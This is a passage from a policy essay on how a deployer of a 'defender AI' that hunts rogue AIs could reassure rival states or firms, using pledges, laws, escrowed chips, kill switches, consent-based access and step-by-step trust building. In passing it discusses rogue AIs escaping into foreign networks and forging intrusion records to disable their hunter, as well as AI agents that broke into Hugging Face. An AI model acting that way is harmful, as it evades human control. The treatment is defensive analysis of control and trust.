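Even the 12-point penalty may not be dependable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and found no loss of support for a leader who broke a promise to stay out. *Promises or policies?* (Chaudoin, 2014) found that news of a broken trade agreement affected only people who had no opinion on trade policy. Most voters would probably have an opinion about whether their government should hunt down a dangerous AI. Partisanship weakens the penalty further. *When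 Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter?* (2025) found, in four experiments with 7,030 people in two countries, that people played down promises broken by leaders of their own side.

There is some evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking their word regardless of party. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, reported in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for failing to carry out a threat. But that experiment tested a threat, and in the study by Levy and colleagues a president lost 22 points for abandoning a threat, nearly twice as many as for abandoning a promise to stay out of a conflict.

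Foreign governments may be a better audience, since they have no reason to welcome a broken pledge. Patell and Guest worry that a state with overwhelming power could stop caring what others think of it, although they expect it would still lose the benefits of peaceful leadership by breaking its pledge. The owner of a defender AI would still need trade and allies, so other governments should keep more leverage over it than in Patell and Guest's scenario.

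A deployer can also make its promise more specific, so that breaking it is harder to excuse. Levy and colleagues suspect that respondents heard "stay out" as "stay out for now". The agency could name the networks it will not enter, rule out exceptions for emergencies, and require an outside body to examine the evidence of a rogue AI before any entry without consent. An agency that went in anyway would have publicly broken a specific rule and could not cite secret intelligence as an excuse.

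### Rules inside the deployer

A government can also restrict itself through its own procedures and laws. The table shows how four proposals from Patell and Guest would apply to the security agency.

| Rule | What it would require of the agency | What a breach would cost | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model specification | The defender AI refuses to enter a network without the operator's consent | Embarrassment, if outsiders notice | The developer, by retraining the system |
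| A fixed procedure for changing the specification | Staff log and audit every removal of a limit, and few people may use the unrestricted version | Delay, a paper trail, and trouble for officials who skip it | The agency's leaders |
| Limits on secret programmes | Legislators learn that the system exists and what it may do | A conflict with the legislature, which controls the agency's budget | The legislature, or officials who hide the programme better |
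| Legislative control of first use | Legislators approve any attack on foreign networks in advance | Hearings, lost funding and a public accusation of illegality | A later legislature, or government lawyers who read the law narrowly |

A model specification is a document describing how a developer wants an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into it, in line with pledges the United States has already made in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Training a model to follow its specification sometimes fails, and a deployer can remove the rule, but Patell and Guest still see some value in it as a sign that the country continues to care about sovereignty.

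The procedure for changing the published specification matters more to a rival than the specification's wording. If the agency has to announce each change and wait 60 days before it takes effect, the rival gets 60 days' warning. However, the rival can read only the published specification, so it would not know if the agency ran a second copy of the system under different rules.

The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive projects in Special Access Programs, which strictly limit who may know about them. The defence secretary can "waive" a programme, which leaves certain information out of the reports to Congress so that only a few members and staff on the defence and intelligence committees receive it. Patell and Guest propose banning waivers for weapons derived from AI. They also propose that the Pentagon state that it will use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that it include the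 official in charge of defence policy in the diplomacy.

A foreign government would see none of the resulting reports and would gain only indirectly, because the more legislators know about a plan, the more likely it is that someone will object to it or leak it. Patell and Guest also warn that announcing new rules for secret AI weapons suggests that such weapons are coming, which could alarm the rival the rules were meant to reassure.

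US presidents have used force without asking Congress, even though the constitution gives it the power to declare war, so legislative control of first use may be weaker than it looks. Under the War Powers Resolution a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and end them within 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". In 2018 government lawyers argued that strikes on Syria were too limited to count as war under the constitution. In 2025 the Trump administration held that it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

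An attack by a defender AI would fit these laws even less well. One proposed reform, the War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas software could cripple a rival's networks in an hour with no soldier present. Congress never passed that bill or the more ambitious ones that followed.

The rules on covert action fit a defender AI more closely. A president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins, but Patell and Guest list exceptions. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight senior members of Congress, and may keep the operation from the full committees by renewing the claim of extraordinary circumstances after 180 days. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires only that the committees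 be told "in a timely fashion". If the armed forces ran the defender AI, even these rules might not apply, because since 2018 American law has classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which has separate reporting requirements.

A law written for defender AI could close some of these gaps by treating any entry into a foreign network without consent as a use of force that needs prior approval. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only about a day to gain administrator-level access, and a legislature can rarely debate and vote that quickly. Congress could approve in advance all hunts that the foreign operator consents to, and require a vote or a court order for the rest. A rogue AI would then have more time in the networks of operators who refuse consent. A rival government might find that acceptable, since it could always choose to consent.

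These laws would also bind only a country whose legislature and courts can defy its leader. Rivals would have little reason to trust identical laws passed by a one-party state.

### Chips held in another country

A pledge or a law depends on someone being willing to punish the deployer, while a forfeit, such as a refundable deposit with a neutral bank, puts something valuable out of the deployer's reach beforehand. Patell and Guest explore this kind of arrangement, known as escrow, and find three difficulties.

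One problem is that a deposit no longer deters an attack once it is returned. If the bank repays the agency after five years, the agency can attack the following week without losing the deposit. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that never has to be returned because the owner can keep using it. The deployer would house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and run its programs on them remotely. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

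A deposit large enough to outweigh a decisive advantage might also be politically impossible, and AI could make the deployer so rich that it no longer cared about losing the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or including things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. Chips also lose value as they age. At 30 per cent a year, chips worth 100 today would be worth about 34 after three years, so the deployer would have to keep replacing them.

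The deployer might also take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. If the host would succeed in destroying the chips four times in five, the agency's expected loss would be only 80 per cent of their value, and it would take chips worth 125 to offset a gain of 100.

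A forfeit may also fail to deter if its owner does not expect to lose it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had roughly 300 billion dollars of central bank reserves in countries that opposed the invasion. Those governments froze the money within days, then argued for years about whether they could lawfully confiscate it. The risk of losing the money did not deter the invasion, perhaps because Russian leaders did not expect to lose it. Nobody had told them in advance what would happen to it. A forfeit for a defender AI would need written conditions for seizing it, a named judge and a host country that had already passed the necessary law.

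The host is hard to choose because the rival would not trust a close ally of the deployer to seize the chips, and the deployer would not trust a friend of the rival to leave them alone. The arrangement would be more useful if the deployer ran the defender AI on the chips abroad, because the host could then stop an attack by cutting the power, as well as punish one by seizing the chips. But a rogue AI would know which building to target, and the deployer could keep a spare copy of the system at home.

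### Assets that lock after an attack

The deployer could avoid relying on a foreign host by building a mechanism to detect any attack it launches and disable its own assets in response. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. Their simple example is a switch that cuts power to important American military data centres if the United States launches a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

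One precedent for an automatic penalty is the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any country in the agreement could report a serious Iranian breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on governments being willing to enforce it.

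The trigger for the agency's defender AI could be a record, kept by the neutral operator of its gateway, that the AI had entered the rival's networks without consent. The mechanism would then cancel the digital keys the AI needs to run. This would penalise an attack and stop it if it was still in progress, as long as the agency had no copy that could run without the keys.

The danger is a false alarm. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary might forge the evidence that sets off the lock. A rogue AI also has a motive to do so, since a forged record of an intrusion would switch off the defender AI hunting it. Even a benign agency therefore has to allow for losing its forfeit by mistake. If the forfeit is 100 and the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent, its expected loss is 5. That is less than the 10 it would lose if the rival took preventive action, so it should accept the forfeit. If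 the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent, it should refuse.

A temporary lock makes mistakes less harmful. The mechanism could suspend the defender AI for two days while a panel from both countries examines the evidence, and destroy something valuable only if the panel confirms the breach. But two days is a long time during an outbreak, so the agency would want another trusted defender ready to take over. A state could also escape the mechanism by building a new system outside it, a weakness of every device that restrains a single system.

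### Systems that can work only in defence

The strongest device would prevent the deployer from attacking, rather than punish it afterwards. As Patell and Guest recount, Drexler (1987) proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in attack. He argued that defence has usually required weapons that are also useful for offence, but that a system able to sense its surroundings might fire only after an enemy had attacked. In Jervis's terms, such a weapon would make defence easy to distinguish from offence.

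Patell and Guest set three conditions for it to work. Rivals must be confident that the weapon really has these limits, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the deployer is not building replacements without them. Active shields must make up a large enough part of the arsenal, since a state could otherwise attack with its other weapons. Neither side should be able to fool the weapon. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

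A simpler limit is easier to check. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace only needs to detect its location, whereas one built never to strike first would need a way to determine who started the war. Patell and Guest add that even an imperfect shield could help if it made defence likely to succeed and a first strike likely to fail.

Consent would be a better test than location of where a defender AI may act, because a rival's company may rent servers in the deployer's own country and a rogue AI may hide behind addresses all over the world. Operators who want protection would install a small program giving the defender AI access that they could withdraw at any time. The defender AI would then need no tools for breaking into computers, because the operators would have let it in. This would remove most of the capability that frightens the rival, but the defender AI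 could no longer pursue a rogue AI into the machines of anyone who hadn't signed up.

The rival would still need to check that the system lacks those tools, which is hard for reasons already given. The condition about the rest of the arsenal would also be a problem for the security agency, which presumably employs human hackers. It would probably be less of a problem for the firm, because a company with no other means of attack has much less to fall back on. A consent-based defender AI may therefore largely reassure a competing firm but leave a rival state unconvinced.

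### Company promises made and dropped in 2026

AI companies have made more public promises about their systems than governments have. Three of these, one that Anthropic dropped in 2026 and two that companies made that year, show how much or how little a company can lose by going back on a promise.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next defined capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the more flexible new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But unlike Odysseus, who had ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied,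 Anthropic could release itself from its pledge by publishing a new document.

Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation for the change, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. It argued in the policy itself, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may well be true, but the pledge failed in the circumstances for which people had wanted it, when keeping it would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic drew critical headlines and lost some trust, but it paid no fine and had no deposit to forfeit.

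Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic reports that one of the later revisions lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. These powers make it harder for managers to avoid scrutiny, but the trust cannot fine the company.

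Policies like Anthropic's also served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53, according to GovAI. The law, as enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. They may rewrite the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. A firm that had promised in its framework never to enter competitors' systems could therefore delete the promise before breaking it and avoid even this small penalty. A competitor should ask for a clause under which any weakening takes effect only after a long delay, perhaps a year.

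The second promise came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This promise is easier to police than a pause, because evaluators know when a company sends them away and can tell the public if their contracts allow it. Expelling them would also make the company look as if it had something to hide.

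The company would lose less from a quieter breach, such as letting the evaluators stay but keeping them away from one project, because outsiders might never find out. A competitor should therefore care most about whether evaluators may publish a list of every request the company refused. OpenAI offered to match Anthropic's commitment, so each company has a reason to keep its word while the other does, and an excuse to break it if the other stops.

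Later that month President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk displeasing a government that is both a customer and a regulator, which could be expensive. But Washington would decide which breaches mattered. The accord would not penalize a company that used its defender AI against a Chinese competitor with the government's quiet approval, so a foreign rival should give it almost no weight.

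The firm in the running example could also use ordinary law to bind itself, by signing a contract under which it pays a fixed sum for any intrusion. To deter the firm, the sum must match what it would gain, but American and English courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the harm or to the interest the clause protects. If the firm would gain 100 from an intrusion that costs its competitor 50, a court might strike out a clause that sets the payment at 100. The firm could reduce the risk of a long court fight by having a bank guarantee the payment and release it when a named arbitrator confirms the breach.

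Executives would also face prison for breaking into a competitor's computers, and they cannot pass that penalty on to shareholders. But the main American law against hacking exempts the lawfully authorised work of intelligence agencies, so that deterrent may disappear if the government asks for the intrusion. To give some warning, the firm could publish a statement every month that no government has ordered it to use its defender AI against anyone. If the statements stopped, competitors would know to disconnect their most important systems.

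## Building trust in steps

Contracts, deposits and new laws take months or years to negotiate, and two sides that deeply distrust each other may never agree on the terms. A deployer can instead start on its own with a step small enough to be safe, then take a larger one if the rival responds well.

### Osgood's rules

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the best-known version of this approach, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A year earlier, he told Tocsin, a Harvard peace group, that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope because the great powers were used to responding to each other's moves (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961). If one side's new missile prompts the other to build one, a cut by one side might also prompt the other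 to cut.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland, Oregon magazine, quotes most of Osgood's rules. Under these rules, a state should publicly announce each step before taking it and say that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the opponent may mistake the step for weakness or miss it. The security agency in the running example could announce that from 1 March it will send the rival a record of every hunt it runs on its own networks. If the records arrive on time, the rival will have seen the agency keep a promise.

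The state then takes the step without bargaining over it. Osgood wanted to end the standoff in which each side holds out for concessions from the other. The state explicitly invites the opponent to respond but does not specify how. Osgood also wanted steps in many fields, including science, trade and culture as well as weapons. A rival that refuses to discuss its networks might still agree to exchange research on controlling AI systems.

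If the rival does not respond, the state keeps taking steps for a considerable time, even when relations worsen elsewhere. It can safely be this patient only if it keeps its ability to retaliate. Osgood did not want any step to weaken America's capacity to answer a nuclear attack. Bidgood notes that Osgood's 1980 article put much more emphasis on protecting a state whose opponent takes advantage of it. An agency that followed this rule would share records of past hunts but keep secret how it defends its most important systems.

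The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes the ideal step as small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. The next step should be bigger only if the adversary makes a comparable move. In some cases, any step large enough to convince the adversary may be too large to be safe.

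### Kydd's trust game

Osgood expected opponents to see through insincere initiatives quickly. Andrew Kydd's game, which he published in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book, allows for a more patient liar. Two states meet twice. Each is benign or hostile, and neither knows the other's type. In each round both decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or to take advantage, and they see what the other did before the next round. Yoder and Haynes give these payoffs for a round with a stake of 1:

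| | If the other cooperates | If the other takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A benign state cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| A benign state takes advantage | 1 | 0 |
| A hostile state cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| A hostile state takes advantage | 2 | 0 |

Cooperation makes each side more vulnerable. Suppose the agency and its rival agree to exchange records of AI incidents. Honest records could help the recipient find holes in the sender's defences. A hostile agency could send doctored records and search the rival's real ones for weaknesses.

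A hostile state always loses 1 by cooperating in the first round, because it gets 1 instead of 2 if its partner cooperates and −1 instead of 0 if its partner doesn't. A benign state also loses 1 if its partner takes advantage, but it gains 1 if its partner cooperates. If it thinks the partner is equally likely to be benign or hostile, its expected loss is zero.

In the second round of this game, a hostile state gets 2 by exploiting a trusting partner and a benign state gets 2 by cooperating with one, so both types want trust equally. If each state puts the chance that its partner is benign at t, a good reputation is worth 2t to either type. If the first move were a plain payment, both types would pay up to 2t, and the payment would not show which type a state is. Exposure works better because the hostile type loses more from it. For the benign type, exposure is a gamble, and it may lose nothing.

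### How large the first step must be

Suppose t is one half and a total stake of 100 is split into 10 in the first round and 90 in the second. A hostile state that exploits its partner in the first round gets 10 on average and then nothing, because its partner no longer trusts it. If it cooperates first, it breaks even in the first round and gets 90 on average in the second. A hostile state will therefore cooperate in the first round, so cooperating in that round doesn't show that a state is trustworthy.

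If a stake of 100 is split evenly over two rounds, a hostile state gets 50 whether it takes advantage in the first round or waits for the second. It stops pretending to be benign only when the first round holds more than half the stake. If the first round holds 60, the hostile state gets 60 by taking advantage at once and 40 by waiting. A benign state still cooperates at that size, because cooperating gives it 70 on average and taking advantage gives it 30.

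Let a be the size of the first stake relative to the second. A hostile state plays along as long as a is less than 2t. When t is below one half, a benign state takes the risk as long as a is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). Converting these limits into shares of the total stake gives:

| Each side's estimate that the other is benign | Hostile states play along until the first step holds | Benign states risk it until the first step holds |
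|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50 per cent | Any share |
| 1 in 3 | 40 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 1 in 4 | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 17 per cent | 20 per cent |

Kydd's argument relies on an intermediate level of risk, between the two limits. The gap between them never closes, but at one in ten it runs only from 17 to 20 per cent of everything at stake. No real government could measure the stakes precisely enough to aim for a step in that range.

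A hostile agency will also wait longer to cheat if its rival trusts it more. In the running example, the rival thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the agency is benign. By the same formula, a hostile agency would cooperate as long as the first step held less than 58 per cent of the stake, because it would expect to fool the rival more often later.

Yoder and Haynes tested the game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, who played for small sums of money. They varied the first stake from a fifth of the second to twice the second. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first stake was smallest and nearly 85 per cent when it was largest, so cooperating at a larger first stake was better evidence that a player was benign. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often after a medium-sized first stake,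 as Kydd predicted.

But they cooperated much less than he predicted. Their best rate was just over 40 per cent. Even when players knew there was a two-in-three chance that their partner was benign, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When the chance was only one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even with moderate stakes. Many of the players who should have risked a first move didn't, and these players were slower to trust a partner who had cooperated and worse at guessing the partner's type. Officials may be more calculating than students, but they answer for their mistakes, so it seems unsafe to expect them to be more trusting. An agency whose first step gets no answer should remember that a benign rival could easily have ignored it.

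### When the largest stakes come last

Kydd's formula shows a weakness in building trust through steps of increasing size. The early steps are small because nobody will risk more, so a hostile deployer gives up little by behaving well during them. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler raised this objection to GRIT. As Bidgood reports it, nothing in the strategy ensures that partners who are trustworthy on small matters will remain so when the stakes and the temptation to cheat grow.

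Building trust in steps looks harder with AI than with most weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very rapid leap in capability, since other states could keep pace with gradual gains. If such a leap occurs, nearly everything at stake depends on the last step, and years of good conduct beforehand are weak evidence of what the leading state will do then. Less is at stake with a defender AI, but the pattern is the same. A hostile agency could gain far more once a rival let its system in than it could from an exchange of incident records.

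Building trust in many small steps exposes a hostile deployer early only if the stakes rise slowly enough. A hostile deployer that waits runs the risk that something else, such as an election or a trade quarrel, will end the process first. If the chance of this between one step and the next is 20 per cent, the deployer does better to strike now unless an attack at the next step would be worth at least 1.25 times as much. With smaller increases, it strikes early, while the rival has little to lose. Raising the value of an attack from 10 at the first step to 100 at the last therefore takes eleven increases. If relations are so good that the chance of a collapse is only 5 per cent, it takes about 45, because a hostile deployer can be more confident of reaching the last step.

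Negotiating 45 stages for one piece of software is unrealistic, so it is more practical to shrink the last step. Suppose the final stage lets the agency's system enter only machines that the rival has listed, and a rival engineer controls the off switch. A hostile agency might then gain 12 at that stage instead of 100. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the process collapses first, waiting has an expected gain of 9.6, so a hostile agency that could already gain 10 would strike at once. Good behaviour on the lower steps therefore gives the rival some evidence that the agency is not hostile, and the rival loses little if it has misjudged the agency.

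### Kennedy in 1963

On 10 June 1963, at American University, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to install a hotline. On 5 August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Belfer Center also lists matching reductions in defence budgets, in troops at the front in central Europe and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, some of which came after Kennedy's death.

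Kennedy gave up little. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, he could resume testing whenever he liked, and both sides could go on testing underground. Khrushchev's bombers were becoming less important as missiles replaced them. But each side could check whether the other was testing in the atmosphere, since an explosion there spreads fallout that other countries can detect.

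It is less certain whether the speech caused what followed. American and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and Khrushchev had agreed to new talks in Moscow shortly before Kennedy spoke. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders the previous autumn. Relations between the Soviet Union and China were also collapsing that summer, which gave Khrushchev another reason to settle with the West.

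It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center article says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bidgood found two entries for the book in Kennedy's papers, but one is for a copy that a man in Ann Arbor had sent in, which does not prove that Kennedy read it.

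By autumn the exchange was slowing down. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it soon afterwards, thought it had worked too well. Hopes in the West were rising faster than the administration liked, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to propose steps of its own, so Washington had to respond or be blamed for souring relations. An agency that starts such a sequence should expect the rival to propose steps it had not planned for, and should prepare replies and get its allies to agree to them in advance.

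### Gorbachev from 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev's first moves got a much colder reception. In April 1985, a month after taking office, he froze the deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe, and that summer he announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. The Reagan administration dismissed the freeze and the test halt as propaganda, and many Western officials saw the abolition plan the same way. The Soviet Union already had far more medium-range missiles in place than NATO did, and American officials pointed out that it had hurried through a series of tests just before the halt. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, for about 18 months in all, but the United States kept testing and he eventually ended it.

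Gorbachev's later moves persuaded more people. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each admitted the other's inspectors. In May 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. That December, at the United Nations, he said he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return, and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe.

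These moves would have hurt a hostile Soviet Union much more than a test halt, which it could have ended in a day. NATO's planners had long worried about a surprise attack by Soviet tanks stationed in eastern Europe, and a country planning such an attack would have wanted to keep them there. Kydd uses the case as an example of steps that an expansionist leader would have refused to take.

Western leaders still changed their minds slowly and unevenly. In Moscow in May 1988, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, and he said he had been talking about another time. But in January 1989, after Gorbachev's United Nations speech, the new president's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, warned that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. Many remaining doubters changed their minds only after Gorbachev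 let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall later that year.

Historians also disagree about why Gorbachev made these moves. Some stress his ideas about security, some the Soviet Union's failing economy, and others the pressure of Reagan's military build-up. If he retreated because he could no longer afford the army, the cuts were better evidence of Soviet weakness than of Soviet intentions. A rival could say the same about a security agency that gave up capabilities in a year of budget cuts. In both cases, the rival would still be safer, whatever the reason for the cuts.

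### Measuring together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, partly because American officials suspected Soviet cheating. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. Rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk, carried those waves better than rock under the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet test within the limit could appear to exceed it.

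In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests on site. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the team calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. Each side could then use this figure to correct its long-distance readings. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

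Neither side had to take the other's word or reveal how its warheads worked. Both gained a better way to interpret evidence they were already collecting. Brundage cites the experiment as an inspiration for high-profile trials of ways to verify claims about AI, starting with companies' systems. He thinks militaries may eventually test one another's AI directly, though only on stronger foundations than exist today.

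The agency and its rival could run a modest version now. They would set up a test network in a third country, release a harmless stand-in for a rogue AI, and let the defender AI hunt it while the rival's own monitoring tools recorded everything. The rival would learn what a genuine hunt looks like from inside the network being searched, and could compare its recordings with any unfamiliar software it later found.

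Unlike geology, software changes between tests, so the two sides would have to repeat the exercise after every major upgrade. A hostile agency could also use the recordings to disguise a real attack as a hunt. If a visit matches the recordings, the rival should therefore call the agency and ask about it, and never take the match as proof that the visit is harmless.

### A ladder for the security agency

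The steps below run from notifying the rival to acting on its territory by agreement. At every step, the agency stays out of the rival's networks unless the rival invites it in.

| Rung | What the agency does | Reply to look for | Sign to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | Names a duty officer and warns the rival of any rogue AI heading for its networks | The rival names its own officer and answers test calls | The rival uses a warning to attack the machines concerned |
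| 2. Shared records | Sends a record of each hunt at home, with the traces its defender AI leaves | Records of the rival's own AI incidents | The rival sends doctored records, or uses the agency's to break in |
| 3. Joint test | Lets the rival measure a hunt on a test network | The rival puts its own system through the same test | The rival takes the results and refuses a return test |
| 4. Standing observers | Admits the rival's observers to the gateway between its defender AI and the outside world | Equal access to the rival's gateway | The observers collect unrelated secrets |
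| 5. Agreed action abroad | Hunts on machines the rival has listed, while the rival holds the off switch | The rival offers help on the same terms | The rival lures the system into a trap in order to copy it |

The AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might serve as the first rung.

The last column deliberately omits silence. If a step goes unanswered, the agency should repeat it, or try another of the same size, for at least several months. This follows Osgood's advice, and the Purdue experiment suggests that benign partners often fail to answer. If the rival takes advantage, the agency should go back one rung and say publicly why. Returning to the bottom would shut down a working hotline when the two sides most need it.

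The rival needs its own criteria for stopping. It should worry if records arrive late or with gaps, or if the agency keeps postponing a joint test. Any trace of the defender AI outside the listed machines should end the fifth step at once.

A hostile agency could take the first step without giving up anything important, so the rival should learn almost nothing from it except that the two sides can communicate. The second step is a little harder for a hostile agency, because it has to reveal the traces its system leaves or build another system for the attack. By the fourth step, it would have to attack while the rival's observers watched or find a hidden route. Brundage similarly suggests exchanging information a little at a time as trust grows.

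The firm and its competitor could follow the same steps, with some changes. Their lawyers would check what competition law lets them tell each other, and an outside auditor could replace the observers, since neither company would want the other's engineers at its gateway. They could probably move through the steps faster than the two states, because a court could award damages if one of them misused what it saw.

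### Whether there is time

Eight weeks passed between Kennedy's speech and a signed treaty, but diplomats had already spent almost five years preparing one. American and Soviet scientists completed both explosions of the Joint Verification Experiment within four months of their governments' formal agreement to hold it, but the treaty they were trying to rescue was already 14 years old. Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations came more than three and a half years after his missile freeze.

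If each step took eight weeks, the agency would reach the last one in about nine months. AI companies replace their systems faster than that. Anthropic released a model based on Mythos about two months after withholding Mythos itself, and OpenAI had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra the month after announcing it. By the time the rival's observers arrived at the gateway, the recordings from the joint test could be of software the agency no longer used.

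The agency can save time by taking the first three steps together, since a duty officer, a set of records and a test network commit neither side to much. It should put most of its effort into the parts that would still be useful after an upgrade, such as the officers on the hotline, the observers at the gateway and the off switch. The second joint test should also take much less time than the first.

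A benign agency could also wait for the rival to respond to each step before giving its defender AI new powers abroad. It can accept that delay only while no dangerous rogue AI is loose. If one spread into the rival's networks when the two sides had completed only two steps, the agency would be tempted to skip to the fifth and enter those networks uninvited. It would do better to send the rival whatever it needed to recognise the rogue AI, and let the rival's own staff search for it. They would probably be slower, and some copies would escape, but the rival would not have to wonder what else the agency had done inside its networks.

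## Finding out how the rival has read the signal

The agency in the running example may confine its defender AI, admit inspectors and send its incident records on time, and still not know whether the rival believes it. Yoder and Haynes distinguish two meanings of credibility. A signal is objectively credible if benign states are more likely to send it than hostile ones, and a formal model can show when that is so. It is subjectively credible if the officials who see it change their minds. Models of signalling usually take subjective credibility for granted because they assume that the receiver reasons as the sender expects, but experiments suggest that receivers often don't.

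### How receivers behave in experiments

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek describes three controlled experiments on sunk costs. He gave randomly chosen players a stronger reason than others to fight. A player could then back up its threat by paying a sum it would never recover, and a second player decided whether to stay out of the dispute. Players with a strong reason to fight were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But the second players' decisions did not match what the payers expected. Quek calls this a gap between senders and receivers.

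Quek's players were sending threats, so the result applies only loosely to reassurance. It still gives a deployer reason not to judge a signal by how much it cost to send. Officials may also have little practice in interpreting spending meant purely as a signal. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the scholarly literature and found almost no clear-cut cases.

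Players responded much more strongly when the other side gave up future power. In *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), 64 people played a two-stage game in pairs, bargaining over a prize of 10 points. Each side lost 2 points if they went to war. In the first stage, each side could win half the prize by fighting. In the second, player A would grow stronger and could win 7 points, unless it had cut its military investment in the first stage.

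Player B was therefore in much the same position as a rival of a state or firm that deploys a defender AI. It could get 3 points by fighting at once. If it waited, a stronger A could demand all but 1 point, because B would get only 1 point from a later war. If A made the cut, a later war was still worth 3 points to B, so B had no reason to fight at once.

About half the players in A's position chose to make the cut. War followed in 20 per cent of their games, compared with 77 per cent of the others. Because the players chose whether to cut, those who did may have been easier to deal with in other ways, although the difference remained when Quek controlled for the size of their first offers. In a separate set of games where nobody could make the cut, 75 per cent ended in war.

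The cut changed the payoffs on Player B's screen, so B didn't have to guess A's motives. No rival will see a change to a defender AI so clearly. Even in the game, one pair in five fought after a cut, though the model predicts that none would.

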